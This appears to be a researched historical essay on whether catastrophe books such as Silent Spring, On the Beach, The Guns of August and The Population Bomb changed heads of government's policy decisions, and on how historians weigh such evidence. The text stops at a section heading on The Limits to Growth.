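# Popular books about catastrophe and what heads of government did after reading them

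## How to tell whether a book changed a leader's decision

For more than a century, novelists, journalists and scientists have written for general readers about disasters that could kill very many people or end a civilisation. The main theme before 1914 was foreign invasion. Later books covered nuclear war, overpopulation, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Heads of government have read some of these books, and a familiar kind of story is told about them, in which the leader reads the book, is frightened by it, and changes the country's policy.

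In one recent example, George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, in the summer of 2005. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, recalled in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that he then gave her the book and told her the country needed a national strategy. Bush announced a flu plan that autumn, and within days editorial writers credited the book. The Week's *Avian Flu* quoted one at the time who wrote of Bush that the book had "jolted him into action".

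People who say a book changed a leader's decision may be right, but they seldom check whether the book was the cause. A leader who reads a serious book about some danger usually has advisers, newspapers and opponents talking about the same danger, and any of them could have prompted the same decision.

### Four steps from book to policy

"The president read a book and acted" runs together four claims, each harder to show than the one before:

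1. Reach: the leader read the book, or heard its content from someone else, before the decision in question.
2. Agenda effect: the leader ordered a review, a meeting or a report because of the book.
3. Decision effect: a law, budget, treaty or order differed from what it would have been without the book.
4. Lasting effect: years later the changed policy was still in force, with money behind it and people using it.

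Whether a book reached a leader is an ordinary historical fact that a dated letter can establish. Whether it changed a decision depends on what the same leader would have done without reading it, which no one can observe. In practice, there is also a wide gap between putting an idea on the agenda and adopting it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of research on why governments take up some ideas and drop others, treats adoption as a separate step, in which an idea has to beat its competitors and then become formal public policy. A head of government can call a meeting on a whim, but a budget line has to survive opposition from people who wanted the money for something else.

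When a leader quotes a book to support a policy they had already chosen, the book can appear to have influenced the decision. This is called symbolic use, a term from the study of what officials do with research, a field that owes much to the American scholar Carol Weiss. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a study protocol that builds on her typology, lists it as one of three standard categories. The others are instrumental use, in which an official applies a finding directly, for instance by starting or ending a programme, and conceptual use, in which the finding changes how the official sees the issue.

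Weiss did not think instrumental use was common. In her 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises with quotations, she allowed that the occasional study affects a decision directly, usually a minor one, but judged that most leave no "discernible mark" on policy. She thought social research influenced policy mainly through slow "enlightenment", as its general ideas become part of how informed people talk. Conaway, who has spent a career between research and policy, cites a similar line from an earlier Weiss article, which says officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. Later surveys mostly support this view. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy*, a study of public health agencies, found that staff who used research did so mainly to inform their thinking. It also found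 more instrumental than symbolic use, which earlier work had not.

All of this concerns research reports. Thrillers and popular histories are longer, more vivid, and not commissioned by government, but the categories still apply reasonably well. Instrumental use of a book would show up as a decision effect. Conceptual use is harder to trace because it can't be tied to a date. A politician who reads a novel about nuclear war at forty and signs an arms treaty at sixty may have been influenced by it, but archives are unlikely to show how much.

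Symbolic use is also awkward because it looks just like influence from outside. In either case, the leader might name the book in a speech, and an aide might tell a reporter how moved the leader was. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring research impact, points out that officials may not admit to using research symbolically, or may not know they are doing it, so an outsider has to judge their motives.

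The argument over *Balkan Ghosts* shows how hard it is to tell whether a book changed a leader's decision. Robert Kaplan's travel book appeared before Bill Clinton had to decide what to do about the war in Bosnia, and the journalist Elizabeth Drew maintained that it helped to put the president off forceful action in the spring of 1993. By the end of the decade the idea was widespread, and Salon (1999) attributed it simply to "many". Kaplan did not believe it. In *After 'Balkan Ghosts'*, published in the Washington Examiner, he noted that only four of the book's nineteen chapters dealt with the former Yugoslavia, none of them with Bosnia, and that he had been calling for intervention since early 1993. He guessed that the book "supplies handy ammunition whenever inaction is the policy". Kaplan could not know what Clinton was thinking any better than Drew could, and as a hawk he had reason to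 deny that his book had discouraged intervention. But by the time he wrote, Clinton had decided to send troops although the book had not changed, which suggests that something else was driving the policy.

### Testing a case

The first test is whether the leader opened the book before making the decision. If not, the book cannot have changed it. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible, though passing does not prove much. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) contrasts it with the "smoking gun", evidence that strongly supports one explanation without excluding the others, and with the rare "doubly decisive" test, which does both. Even the hoop test requires care, because leaders often make decisions well before announcing them. Budget requests take months to prepare, so a president who reads a book in August and announces a programme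 in November may have approved most of it in June.

The strongest evidence that a book changed a leader's decision would be a document from the time that mentions it, such as a memo ordering a review because of the book or minutes in which the leader brings it up. The lack of any mention is weaker evidence that the book had no effect, since leaders don't usually cite sources when they give instructions. It counts for more when many records survive. If there are hundreds of pages of drafts and minutes and nobody in them refers to the book, those who claim it influenced the decision need to explain why.

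The next check is whether something else, such as an event, an adviser, a campaign or an earlier plan, could account for the same decision. Even professionals often skip this check. In *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, Fairfield and Charman (2025) looked at 56 relevant articles in two leading environmental politics journals. They found only ten with any attempt to weigh rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none with an assessment of which explanation made the evidence more expected. They warn that evidence can fit a favoured theory well and still fit a competitor better. An emotional presidential remark about a book, for example, would be expected if the book had changed the president's mind, but also if the president were selling a programme that officials had been drafting for two years.

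Plans that predate the leader's reading of the book are worth a separate search, because they limit how much the book can have changed. If a draft already existed, the book may still have affected the decision by making the plan bigger or bringing it forward, but that is a smaller effect than the anecdote suggests. A case history cannot measure the size of that effect. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says this kind of enquiry can trace how and why a cause produced a result, but cannot estimate the net effect.

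### Which sources to trust

The best evidence is diaries, memos, minutes and letters written at the time by people who were present, because they did not yet know which decisions would become famous or which book would later get the credit.

Press reports and public remarks from the same months come next. They establish dates better than later recollections do. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Salts His Summer With Eclectic Reading List*, for example, reported in August 2005 that Bush had chosen *The Great Influenza* as one of his holiday books. Such reports are less useful for establishing motives. The information in this case came from the White House, and press offices welcome questions about a president's reading.

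Aides' later memories and leaders' own memoirs are relatively weak evidence that a book changed a decision. An aide may be the only witness to a conversation, but by the time anyone asks, the aide knows how things turned out, has probably told the story before, and has some stake in having been there.

The weakest evidence comes from authors and publishers, who were seldom present when the leader made the decision and who sell more copies if people believe the book influenced it. An author who plays down the book's influence, as Kaplan did, is more credible than one who plays it up.

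The most famous anecdote of this kind has some of the weakest evidence behind it. Abraham Lincoln supposedly greeted Harriet Beecher Stowe, whose novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* attacked slavery, as the little woman whose book had started the Civil War. The remark first appeared in print in 1896, thirty-four years after the meeting, and it came from Stowe's family. Neither Lincoln nor Stowe left a record of it, and the relatives who described the visit disagreed about who had introduced Stowe to Lincoln.

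### Policy windows

The standard explanation for why a book would matter in one year and not in another comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis restate it, policymaking runs in three separate streams. These are problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone wanted them, and politics, which includes elections, public mood and who holds which office. A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a new policy can pass. Attention moves on faster than anyone can draft a good plan from scratch, so the plan generally has to exist beforehand, and most windows close without a new policy.

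A catastrophe book mainly affects the problem stream, because it can make a remote danger vivid to a busy leader. It rarely includes a costed programme, and it cannot supply a majority in the legislature. So if a book did contribute to a decision, we would expect to find that a department already had a plan and that the leader had a political reason to act that year.

This helps explain the successes but also makes them harder to credit to the book. The event that opens the window may also be why the leader read the book, since people read about influenza when it is in the news. The officials who wrote the waiting plan also have good reason to press a helpful book on their boss. If they did, the book was part of their campaign, and the campaign is the better explanation. It is seldom possible to know whether the window would have closed without the book.

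Even the effect of good evidence is hard to separate from other causes. According to the notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, Weiss told an MIT class about DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that it made no difference to later drug use, but districts kept it, partly because they liked having the police get to know the children. When Weiss's team did find many districts cutting back or leaving, eight years after the first evaluation, districts had absorbed the research, but teenage drug use had also stopped looking like a crisis.

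### A worked example

Historians can use Bayes' rule to combine clues of different strength. In the form Fairfield and Charman use, the odds on an explanation after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if its rival is. To estimate that ratio, the historian imagines a world where the explanation is true, then one where its rival is, and asks how surprising the evidence would be in each.

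The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a historian starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain book mattered to a certain decision. Years later, an aide recalls that it did. The aide is perhaps three times as likely to say this if the book mattered as if it didn't. The ratio is no higher because aides also tell these stories about books that changed nothing. The historian then finds an independent memo that is ten times as likely to exist if the book mattered.

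| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Aide's later recollection | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Independent memo of the time | 10 | 30 to 9 | about 77% |
| Draft of the same plan, older than the reading | 1/4 | 30 to 36 | about 45% |

The last row adds a draft that is four times more likely to exist if the book made no difference. With this evidence included, the book's influence on the decision goes from fairly likely to less likely than not.

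The 77% estimate assumes that the memo is independent of the aide's recollection. If the memo's writer was only repeating what the aide had said, the memo adds almost nothing, and the estimate stays near 25%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 2% would reach only about 38% after hearing the aide and reading the memo. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* cautions that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative work, so a result like 77% is not a measurement. The exercise is useful because it requires historians to state how much weight they give a recollection, and it shows that a single recollection should leave most people doubtful.

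### The books nobody counts

Ideally, the starting figure would come from a count of all the catastrophe books that heads of government have read and how many of them changed something. No such count exists, and the stories that survive are a poor substitute because people retell successes. Journalists may write about a president who launched a programme after reading a book, but they rarely write about one who read a book and did nothing.

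Bush's reading is unusually well documented because he had a reading contest with the political strategist Karl Rove, who described it in *Bush Is a Book Lover* (2008). The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Karl Rove the new Oprah?* reported that Rove won in 2006 by 110 books to 95, and The American Prospect put the president's total over three years at 186. The magazine also suspected that Rove had published the list to make Bush look literate, a purpose such lists can serve. Hardly any of those books has been linked to a policy decision. Two of the three books Bush took to the ranch in August 2005 were a history of salt and a life of Tsar Alexander II, and no one has reported that either affected American policy.

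The more books a leader reads, the more likely it also is that one will match a later government action by chance, and one match is enough for an anecdote about the book's influence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of 186 books had a one in a hundred chance of matching, by luck alone, something the government did soon afterwards. The chance of at least one match would be about 85%.

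Other bestsellers about plague, famine and war were never opened by a leader, and the government of the day did nothing in particular in response. A list of famous cases, however carefully checked, therefore cannot show how often catastrophe books move leaders. Any one story may still be true, but the starting odds for a new case should be low.

### An experiment with mayors

No experiment has randomly assigned books about catastrophe to heads of government. The closest is an experiment with mayors in Brazil, who are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the national confederation of municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. Of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people, they invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session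 on research showing that reminder letters get more taxpayers to pay on time, with the other 937 as a comparison group. Mayors who attended also received a short printed brief.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Interviewers who did not know which municipalities had received invitations telephoned the mayors and their tax officials 15 to 24 months later, and reached someone in 81% of the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3).

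So information can sometimes change what elected executives do. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 21 points, but three other findings make it more believable. The tax officials' answers gave nearly the same estimate as the mayors'. Both groups' beliefs about how well the letters work had become more accurate. The session had no effect on the use of electronic procurement, which it had not covered.

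The same figures are relevant to stories that say a president acted because of a book. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the control group, about 42% of them sent letters, and 32% would have done so without the session. So roughly one in four of the attending mayors who sent letters did so because of the session. Someone who credited the talk whenever a mayor attended it and then adopted the policy, which was chosen because it was easy, would have been wrong about three times in four.

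Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder letters they chose to study are cheap, simple and politically harmless, and a third of the towns in the control group already used them. A vaccine stockpile or an arms treaty is none of these things, so a leader persuaded by a book ought to find it much harder to change policy. The mayors also heard the findings from a trusted organisation, in a session that covered what the letters should contain, whereas a catastrophe book often describes the danger at length and leaves the remedy to the reader. The researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

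Other differences might favour books. A president who spends a week with a gripping history takes in far more than a mayor does in 45 minutes, and may be more shaken by it. In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, the same team found that local officials, most of them mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's results, and that about a quarter of participants did not revise their beliefs at all. Leaders vary, so one who responds to a book may be unusual. The mayors' experiment also did not measure the slower routes by which ideas reach policy, through gradual changes in how people think or through pressure from citizens. A book with a million readers may affect a government more by those routes than through the president's own reading of it.

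## Invasion novels, On the Beach, Silent Spring and The Guns of August, 1906–1963

### Le Queux and the German spies

*The Invasion of 1910*, the most famous of William Le Queux's popular thrillers, describes a German army landing in England and capturing London. The Daily Mail serialised it in 1906. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, responded only by complaining in the House of Commons that it would inflame opinion abroad and alarm ignorant people at home.

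The case for Le Queux's influence rests on what Herbert Asquith's government did three years later. In March 1909 it told a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the country's main defence planning body, to find out how much foreign espionage was going on in Britain. The subcommittee's work led to the Secret Service Bureau, the predecessor of both MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, which runs agents abroad. Andrew's *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau* describes how the bureau opened that October with two officers.

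*Early secret agents* (Knightley, 1993) gives the most damaging account of the evidence. The first witness, on 30 March, was Colonel James Edmonds, who ran military counter-intelligence with a staff of two and £200 a year. Edmonds described hordes of German spies. Lord Esher, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether he was worried about all the German waiters. According to Knightley, Edmonds saw that he needed a convincingly detailed list of cases. Le Queux supplied one using fictional cases prepared for his next bestseller, *Spies of the Kaiser*, and the mood in the room changed.

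This account is probably too simple. Edmonds knew Le Queux and used material from him, but most of his cases came from members of the public who had written in about foreigners behaving oddly. Such reports had risen from five in 1907 to 47 in 1908. Edmonds depended on them because he had no system for detecting spies himself. Some of the people who wrote in had surely been reading Le Queux, or the newspapers that printed him, and Le Queux also passed on letters from his own readers. One would expect reports of spies to jump after a popular spy story, even if there were no spies.

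The subcommittee made no allowance for this. In its report of 24 July 1909, it declared that the evidence "left no doubt" about "an extensive system of German espionage", according to a passage from Andrew's history of MI5 that AbeBooks reproduces. The full committee's *Minutes of 103rd Meeting* (1909), which have the same date, cover the report. The German navy did have a few agents in British ports, but nobody ever found the invasion network described in the novels.

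Other people wanted an inquiry too. *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* (Hiley, 2009) reports that in June 1907 the military correspondent of The Times led a group of strategists to the home of Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, to ask him to join them in calling for an official investigation of the German threat. In March 1909, the month the subcommittee began work, Parliament and the press were in an uproar over German battleship building. The director of military operations also wanted agents in Germany, so the half of the bureau responsible for them would have been useful to him even if there had been no German spies in Britain.

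The publisher of a modern edition of Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser* credits the novel with "a major part in the formation of MI5". Le Queux and his readers seem to have supplied some of the evidence, so a modest effect on the decision is plausible. Any effect came through a colonel's files, though, and there is no sign that Asquith had read either book. The policy lasted, and Knightley estimates that Britain's intelligence services had 25,000 people or more at the height of the Cold War.

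### On the Beach

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) is set in Australia after a nuclear war killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. Air currents are carrying the fallout south, and the characters wait to die. The book sold very well, but the Eisenhower administration paid it little attention until Hollywood filmed it. United Artists planned to open the film on 17 December 1959 in the United States and fifteen cities abroad, including Moscow, according to *Preparing for the release of "On the Beach"* (Langbart, 2017).

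The Operations Coordinating Board, which supervised how national security policy was carried out, discussed the film of *On the Beach* over lunch on 12 November. The CIA's *Resume of OCB Luncheon Meeting, 12 November 1959* (1959) records concern about "psychological difficulties" for a country whose war plans relied on nuclear weapons. Some members also thought the film would make it harder to defend further nuclear tests. The United States Information Agency (USIA), which handled publicity abroad, had already told its field offices that the United States did not endorse the story.

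The cabinet discussed the film on 11 December. Eisenhower was abroad, so Vice President Richard Nixon chaired the meeting. The archival study *Fallout On the Beach* quotes the minutes. The head of USIA said that it was not the government's job to criticise or suppress a film, but that officials should avoid supporting its errors. Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defence, called the film "very harmful" because it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged people from preparing.

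Ministers also had guidance that USIA had issued a week earlier. Its drafters feared that audiences would demand "radical solutions", meaning a ban on the bomb, instead of negotiated disarmament with inspections. USIA told diplomats to steer private conversations towards such disarmament and to explain that a northern war would kill nobody in the southern hemisphere. The Atomic Energy Commission supplied questions and answers on the science, which USIA sent to its posts on 30 December (Langbart, 2025, *More on preparing for the release of "On the Beach"*). The answers relied on a congressional study of a hypothetical war that killed 30% of Americans, which shelters could supposedly cut to 3%.

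*Fallout On the Beach* argues that these answers missed Shute's premise that the warring countries had added cobalt to their bombs to make the fallout last for years. It adds that secret military estimates were much grimmer than official public statements. Both criticisms are fair, although no country is known to have deployed a cobalt bomb, and the commission had reason to call the plot unrealistic.

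If the film had changed any policy, it would most likely have been the one on nuclear testing. The United States had suspended its tests while it negotiated with the Soviet Union, and the suspension was due to expire on 31 December. The cabinet discussed whether to resume testing on the same day it discussed the film. *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird* (1959) covers the difficulty of detecting underground explosions, the weapons that new tests might yield, and the awkwardness of resuming just before a summit and an election. Neither the film nor the novel appears in it, although the head of USIA was at the meeting. The cabinet left the choice to Eisenhower, who announced on 29 December that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The United States did not test again until 1961.

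Eisenhower already knew that nuclear war would be a disaster before Shute's novel appeared. In January 1956, more than a year earlier, he had studied projections of a Soviet attack and written in his diary that recovery would mean "digging ourselves out of the ashes". The film did get onto the cabinet's agenda, which is rare for a film, but the resulting plan was for answering the public in order to protect the existing policy.

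### Silent Spring reaches Kennedy

Rachel Carson was a marine biologist who had worked for the Interior Department and written bestsellers about the sea. In *Silent Spring* she argued that DDT and other synthetic pesticides were spreading through soil, water and food chains, killing wildlife and endangering people. The New Yorker printed long extracts on 16, 23 and 30 June 1962, according to The Pop History Dig's *Power in the Pen*. The book came out on 27 September.

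Between those dates, on 29 August, a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he had considered having the Agriculture Department or the Public Health Service look more closely at the side effects of DDT. Kennedy said yes, and that the departments were already examining the matter, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962).

Nobody asked Kennedy whether he had read the book, which was not yet in the shops, though some later accounts say the reporter did. Audubon's *Rachel Carson and JFK, an Environmental Tag Team* says Kennedy and his wife read the extracts in The New Yorker, but gives no source. Kennedy's answer at least shows that he knew what Carson had written about before he acted, which is enough to establish that her work had reached him.

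According to Audubon, Kennedy announced the next day that a special panel of his Science Advisory Committee would study pesticides. The Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* attributes this directly to the extracts, which it says disturbed him. The timing is consistent with this, and Kennedy named Carson unprompted in the same week as the decision. Because this evidence comes from the leader himself, it is better than what exists for most catastrophe books' influence on a leader's agenda.

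The inquiry may also have had other causes. In 1960 Carson had served on a Democratic advisory committee on natural resources and visited the Kennedys' home in Georgetown. On 27 May 1962, before the first extract appeared, an adviser to Interior Secretary Stewart Udall met her to plan how the administration could help publicise the book. Part of the government was therefore already campaigning on her side, and may have wanted an inquiry anyway. Four departments had also set up a Federal Pest Control Review Board in 1961, before she published, to review the government's own spraying programmes.

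The public was also unusually worried about chemicals that summer. Kennedy had opened his news conference on 1 August with thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad and had reached some American patients in trials. Radioactive fallout was in the news too. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* notes that the first pollutant Carson names is strontium 90, a product of nuclear explosions that scientists were then measuring in children's teeth. These scares help to explain why her book caused such a stir, and they might have led to some inquiry into chemicals, but they do not explain why the inquiry was into pesticides.

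### What the chemical industry said

The industry responded partly with intimidation. Velsicol, a pesticide maker, threatened to sue The New Yorker and Carson's publisher, and one of its lawyers accused her of being a communist sympathiser who wanted to shrink the American food supply, according to Macmillan's *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*. Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody in which insects ruin the harvest and disease returns in a country without pesticides.

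The parody reflected a serious complaint from critics, reported by Distillations, that Carson had left out the benefits of pesticides, above all larger harvests and malaria control. Defenders of DDT later added that it had a good record on human health and that the substitutes cost more and were more dangerous to the people spraying them.

*Use of Pesticides*, released by President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee on 15 May 1963, opens with the gains from pesticides and concludes that their use must continue. It describes residues on food sold across state lines as low and rarely above the legal limits.

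The panel's view of the hazards was much closer to Carson's. Americans with no special exposure carried an average of 12 parts per million of DDT in their body fat, compared with 2 parts in England and Germany. The government had set legal limits for residues of several compounds, including dieldrin and chlordane, although no one had found a dose of these that left test animals unharmed. The Federal Pest Control Review Board was made up of the departments whose programmes it reviewed, and it had never recommended stopping any of them. The federal government funded about $20 million of pest control in 1962 but set aside nothing to study how the spraying affected the environment.

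The panel recommended, among other things:

- regular monitoring of pesticide levels in people, food, wildlife, air, water and soil
- a fresh review of residue limits that rested on weak data
- less use of persistent pesticides, with their elimination as the eventual goal
- more research on chemicals that break down quickly or kill only the target pest, and on non-chemical methods
- an end to "protest registration", which let a company sell a product that the Agriculture Department had refused to approve
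- legal protection for fish and wildlife, and public education about the dangers

The panel also named the book, writing that until Carson published *Silent Spring*, "people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides". It is rare for a government document of the time to credit a catastrophe book. However, the panel credited it with informing the public and did not say why Kennedy had commissioned the report.

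### From the report to the ban

When Kennedy released the report, he said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations and prepare legislation. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings the following day, and Carson testified on 4 June. According to the U.S. Senate hearing record, the agriculture secretary told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he strongly supported ending protest registration. Congress ended it in 1964 and required registration numbers on labels, another of the panel's proposals.

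The Agriculture Department had wanted both changes before the panel recommended them and they became law. In its report, the panel presented its opposition to protest registration as agreement with the department, and noted that the department had recommended the label numbers. The proposals did not originate with Carson or Kennedy, but *Silent Spring* helped to open a policy window for them. Without the book, they might have waited for years.

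The ban on DDT, the policy most people associate with the book, took much longer. The EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), by the Environmental Protection Agency that eventually imposed the ban, gives most of the steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1957–58 | The Forest Service stops spraying DDT near water in specified areas, and the Agriculture Department starts to phase it out of its own programmes |
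| 1959 | American use peaks at about 80 million pounds a year |
| 1962–63 | Carson publishes *Silent Spring*, and Kennedy's panel reports |
| 1964 | The interior secretary tells staff to avoid DDT and related compounds where substitutes exist |
| 1967 | The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups begin to go to court |
| 1967–70 | The Agriculture Department cancels permission for many uses, including on dozens of food crops |
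| January 1971 | The new EPA, under a court order, gives notice that it will cancel the remaining uses |
| June 1972 | The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, bans nearly all of them from the end of the year |

DDT use began to fall before Carson published. By 1971, a year before the ban, it was down to about 13 million pounds, less than a fifth of its peak. *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), the agency's press release, attributes the decline to insect resistance, better alternatives, public and user concern, and government restrictions since 1969. Carson can take some credit for the public concern, but farmers would have stopped using much of their DDT without her, because it had become less effective.

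Even in 1972, the DDT ban might not have happened. After a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses, the examiner recommended withdrawing all the cancellations, but Ruckelshaus overruled him, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1974) recounts. By then Kennedy had been dead for more than eight years. Richard Nixon was president, and an oil spill off Santa Barbara, a fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and the huge first Earth Day of 1970 had made the environment a subject politicians could not ignore.

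Kennedy's report gave official backing to the case for restricting DDT, and three later government committees also recommended phasing it out. But pressure from campaigners and judges forced a decision. *Silent Spring* probably helped to cause the ban, mainly by changing the views of the public and a generation of environmental lawyers, and less by influencing Kennedy in 1962.

The ban on DDT has held since a federal appeals court upheld it in December 1973. The EPA allowed some emergency spraying, notably against a moth epidemic in north-western forests in 1974, but in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton. The agency went on to ban or severely restrict all six of the compounds Carson had attacked. The order did not cover public health uses or exports, so the common charge that it outlawed DDT against malaria abroad is wrong. The industry's objection to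 the substitutes was stronger, because some were so poisonous that the government had to run a programme teaching farmers to handle them.

### The Guns of August and the missile crisis

At the news conference where he mentioned Carson, Kennedy was also asked several questions about Soviet activity in Cuba. He said that invading the island would be a mistake and could have very serious consequences. Seven weeks later he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. The best-known story about a president and a book, that of Kennedy and The Guns of August, comes from the crisis that followed.

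Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the first month of the First World War, came out early in 1962. President Kennedy took from it that rigid mobilisation plans had dragged Europe's governments into a war that their diplomats could not stop. Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, included the book in his account of the Cuban missile crisis, the posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969). In the passages that the Library of America quotes, the president tells him that he will not follow a course that would let anyone write "a comparable book about this time" called *The Missiles of October*. He also wishes he could send Tuchman's book to every officer in the Navy, though he says "they probably wouldn't read it".

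Kennedy almost certainly read *The Guns of August*. General Maxwell Taylor, his chief military adviser, recalled that he often quoted it as proof that generals tend to offer a single solution, leaving politicians to choose between an inflexible war plan and nothing. Ted Sorensen, his speechwriter, was still comparing 1914 with 1962 at a 1987 conference of Cuban missile crisis veterans. Their recollections agree on the essentials, though they are not fully independent, because the men had worked closely together and had years to hear one another's stories.

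*Thirteen Days* is a weaker source on what happened in the meetings. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his discussions with the Executive Committee, his advisers during the crisis. The historian Sheldon Stern, who recalls in an essay for History News Network that he was the first outsider allowed to hear all the tapes, found that they contradict parts of the memoir. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern rejects Robert Kennedy's portrayal of himself as a dove, finding him considerably more hawkish in the meetings than the memoir suggests. This does not prove that Robert Kennedy invented the remarks about Tuchman, which he placed in conversation with his brother and which the recorder could easily have missed. But the memoir needs support from other sources, and the familiar quotations about Tuchman's book come from recollections, not from the tapes.

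The tapes do confirm Kennedy's general attitude. He resisted his generals' calls for an air strike and was willing to trade away American missiles in Turkey to end the confrontation. But he had reasons for that attitude before Tuchman's book came out in 1962. The failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961 had taught him to distrust confident military advice. Two months later, at his Vienna summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, he warned so often about war through "miscalculation" that Khrushchev lost his temper over the word.

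Kennedy's central decision was to put a naval "quarantine" around Cuba instead of bombing it. The critic Robert Zaretsky, whom the Library of America cites, wonders whether Kennedy found "a prescription for action" in Tuchman's account of the British naval blockade of Germany. Neither Taylor nor Robert Kennedy says in his recollection that the president chose the quarantine because of Tuchman. A blockade was also an obvious option for a country with a far stronger navy in the Caribbean, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised it on the first day. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, which was reason enough to try something else first.

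*The Guns of August* may still have influenced Kennedy in a way that is harder to establish. It gave him a vivid example of something he already feared, and a respectable way to argue with generals who had far more military experience than he did. That could have strengthened his resolve on a day when most of his advisers wanted to attack. It is equally possible that he would have held the same position without the book and only quoted it in support. The surviving evidence does not settle which.

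## The Population Bomb, The Limits to Growth and population policy, 1968–1980

### Ehrlich and Nixon

In May 1968, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, a cheap paperback that opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. He also blamed population growth for smog, urban riots and the Vietnam War, according to an article in The Conversation. He wanted the American government to limit family size with incentives and penalties, and by compulsion if those failed.

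The head of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, had asked for the book, hoping to influence that year's presidential election. Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks. Hardly anyone noticed it at first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, but by 1971 it had sold more than two million copies.

Richard Nixon won the election, and on 18 July 1969 he sent Congress the first presidential message on population. He called population growth "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny". Nixon asked for a commission to study American population growth and for enough family planning services to reach about five million poor women within five years. Time reported that this would add $150 million to annual federal spending of $64 million. Resources for the Future pointed out that ten years earlier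 Eisenhower had said birth control was not the government's business.

The book came out early enough to have reached Nixon, but the records of the time point to other causes. Three days before the message, he had his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan explain it to Republican leaders in Congress. As Moynihan went through projections of world population, Nixon broke in to say that seven-eighths of the increase had come in places where income per head was under $200 a year. The minutes of that discussion, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Diary of White House Leadership Meetings* (1969), do not mention Ehrlich.

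The proposals also predated the book's fame. Hoff (2010), in *Kick That Population Commission in the Ass*, traces the commission to John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a philanthropist who had spent years promoting birth control abroad and had urged Lyndon Johnson to create such a body. Johnson instead set up an internal committee, which called for more family planning and research in November 1968. He had already tied food aid to birth control, telling an adviser that he would not "piss away foreign aid" on countries that ignored their population problems.

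Nixon inherited the proposals and the people pushing them. His counsellor Arthur Burns argued for a commission early in the administration, and Moynihan later claimed to have written the message. Chester Finn, a White House aide, gave political reasons in his memos. In April 1969 he expected a commission to absorb "much of the political animosity" around the subject, and in July he wanted to "seize the initiative" from Joseph Tydings, a Democratic senator with his own plans. Ehrlich did not become a celebrity until he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in early 1970.

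So advisers, foundations and party competition explain the message well without the book. Ehrlich may have helped afterwards, when Congress passed a family planning law in December 1970 that granted most of Nixon's requests. Hoff notes that Congress consistently underfunded the law, but it was still providing grants to clinics half a century later. Nixon also came to sound more like Ehrlich. In a foreign policy report reproduced in the University of Groningen's *Population Control*, he warned of "a rush toward a Malthusian nightmare". But Thomas Malthus had written about population outrunning food in 1798, and people had been borrowing from him long before Ehrlich did.

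Rockefeller chaired the commission. Its report, *Population and the American Future*, came out in March 1972 and found no substantial benefit in further population growth. Among other things, it recommended that states allow abortion on request and that minors have access to contraception. Nixon (1972) rejected both proposals in *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Population Growth* and called abortion "an unacceptable form of population control". He thanked the members and promised to take their work into account, but did not adopt their goal of a stable population.

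Nixon was up for re-election that November, and the fight over abortion had strengthened Catholic opposition to population policy. The problem also looked less urgent because by 1972 American women were having about two children each on average, slightly too few to replace their generation.

### The computer model behind The Limits to Growth

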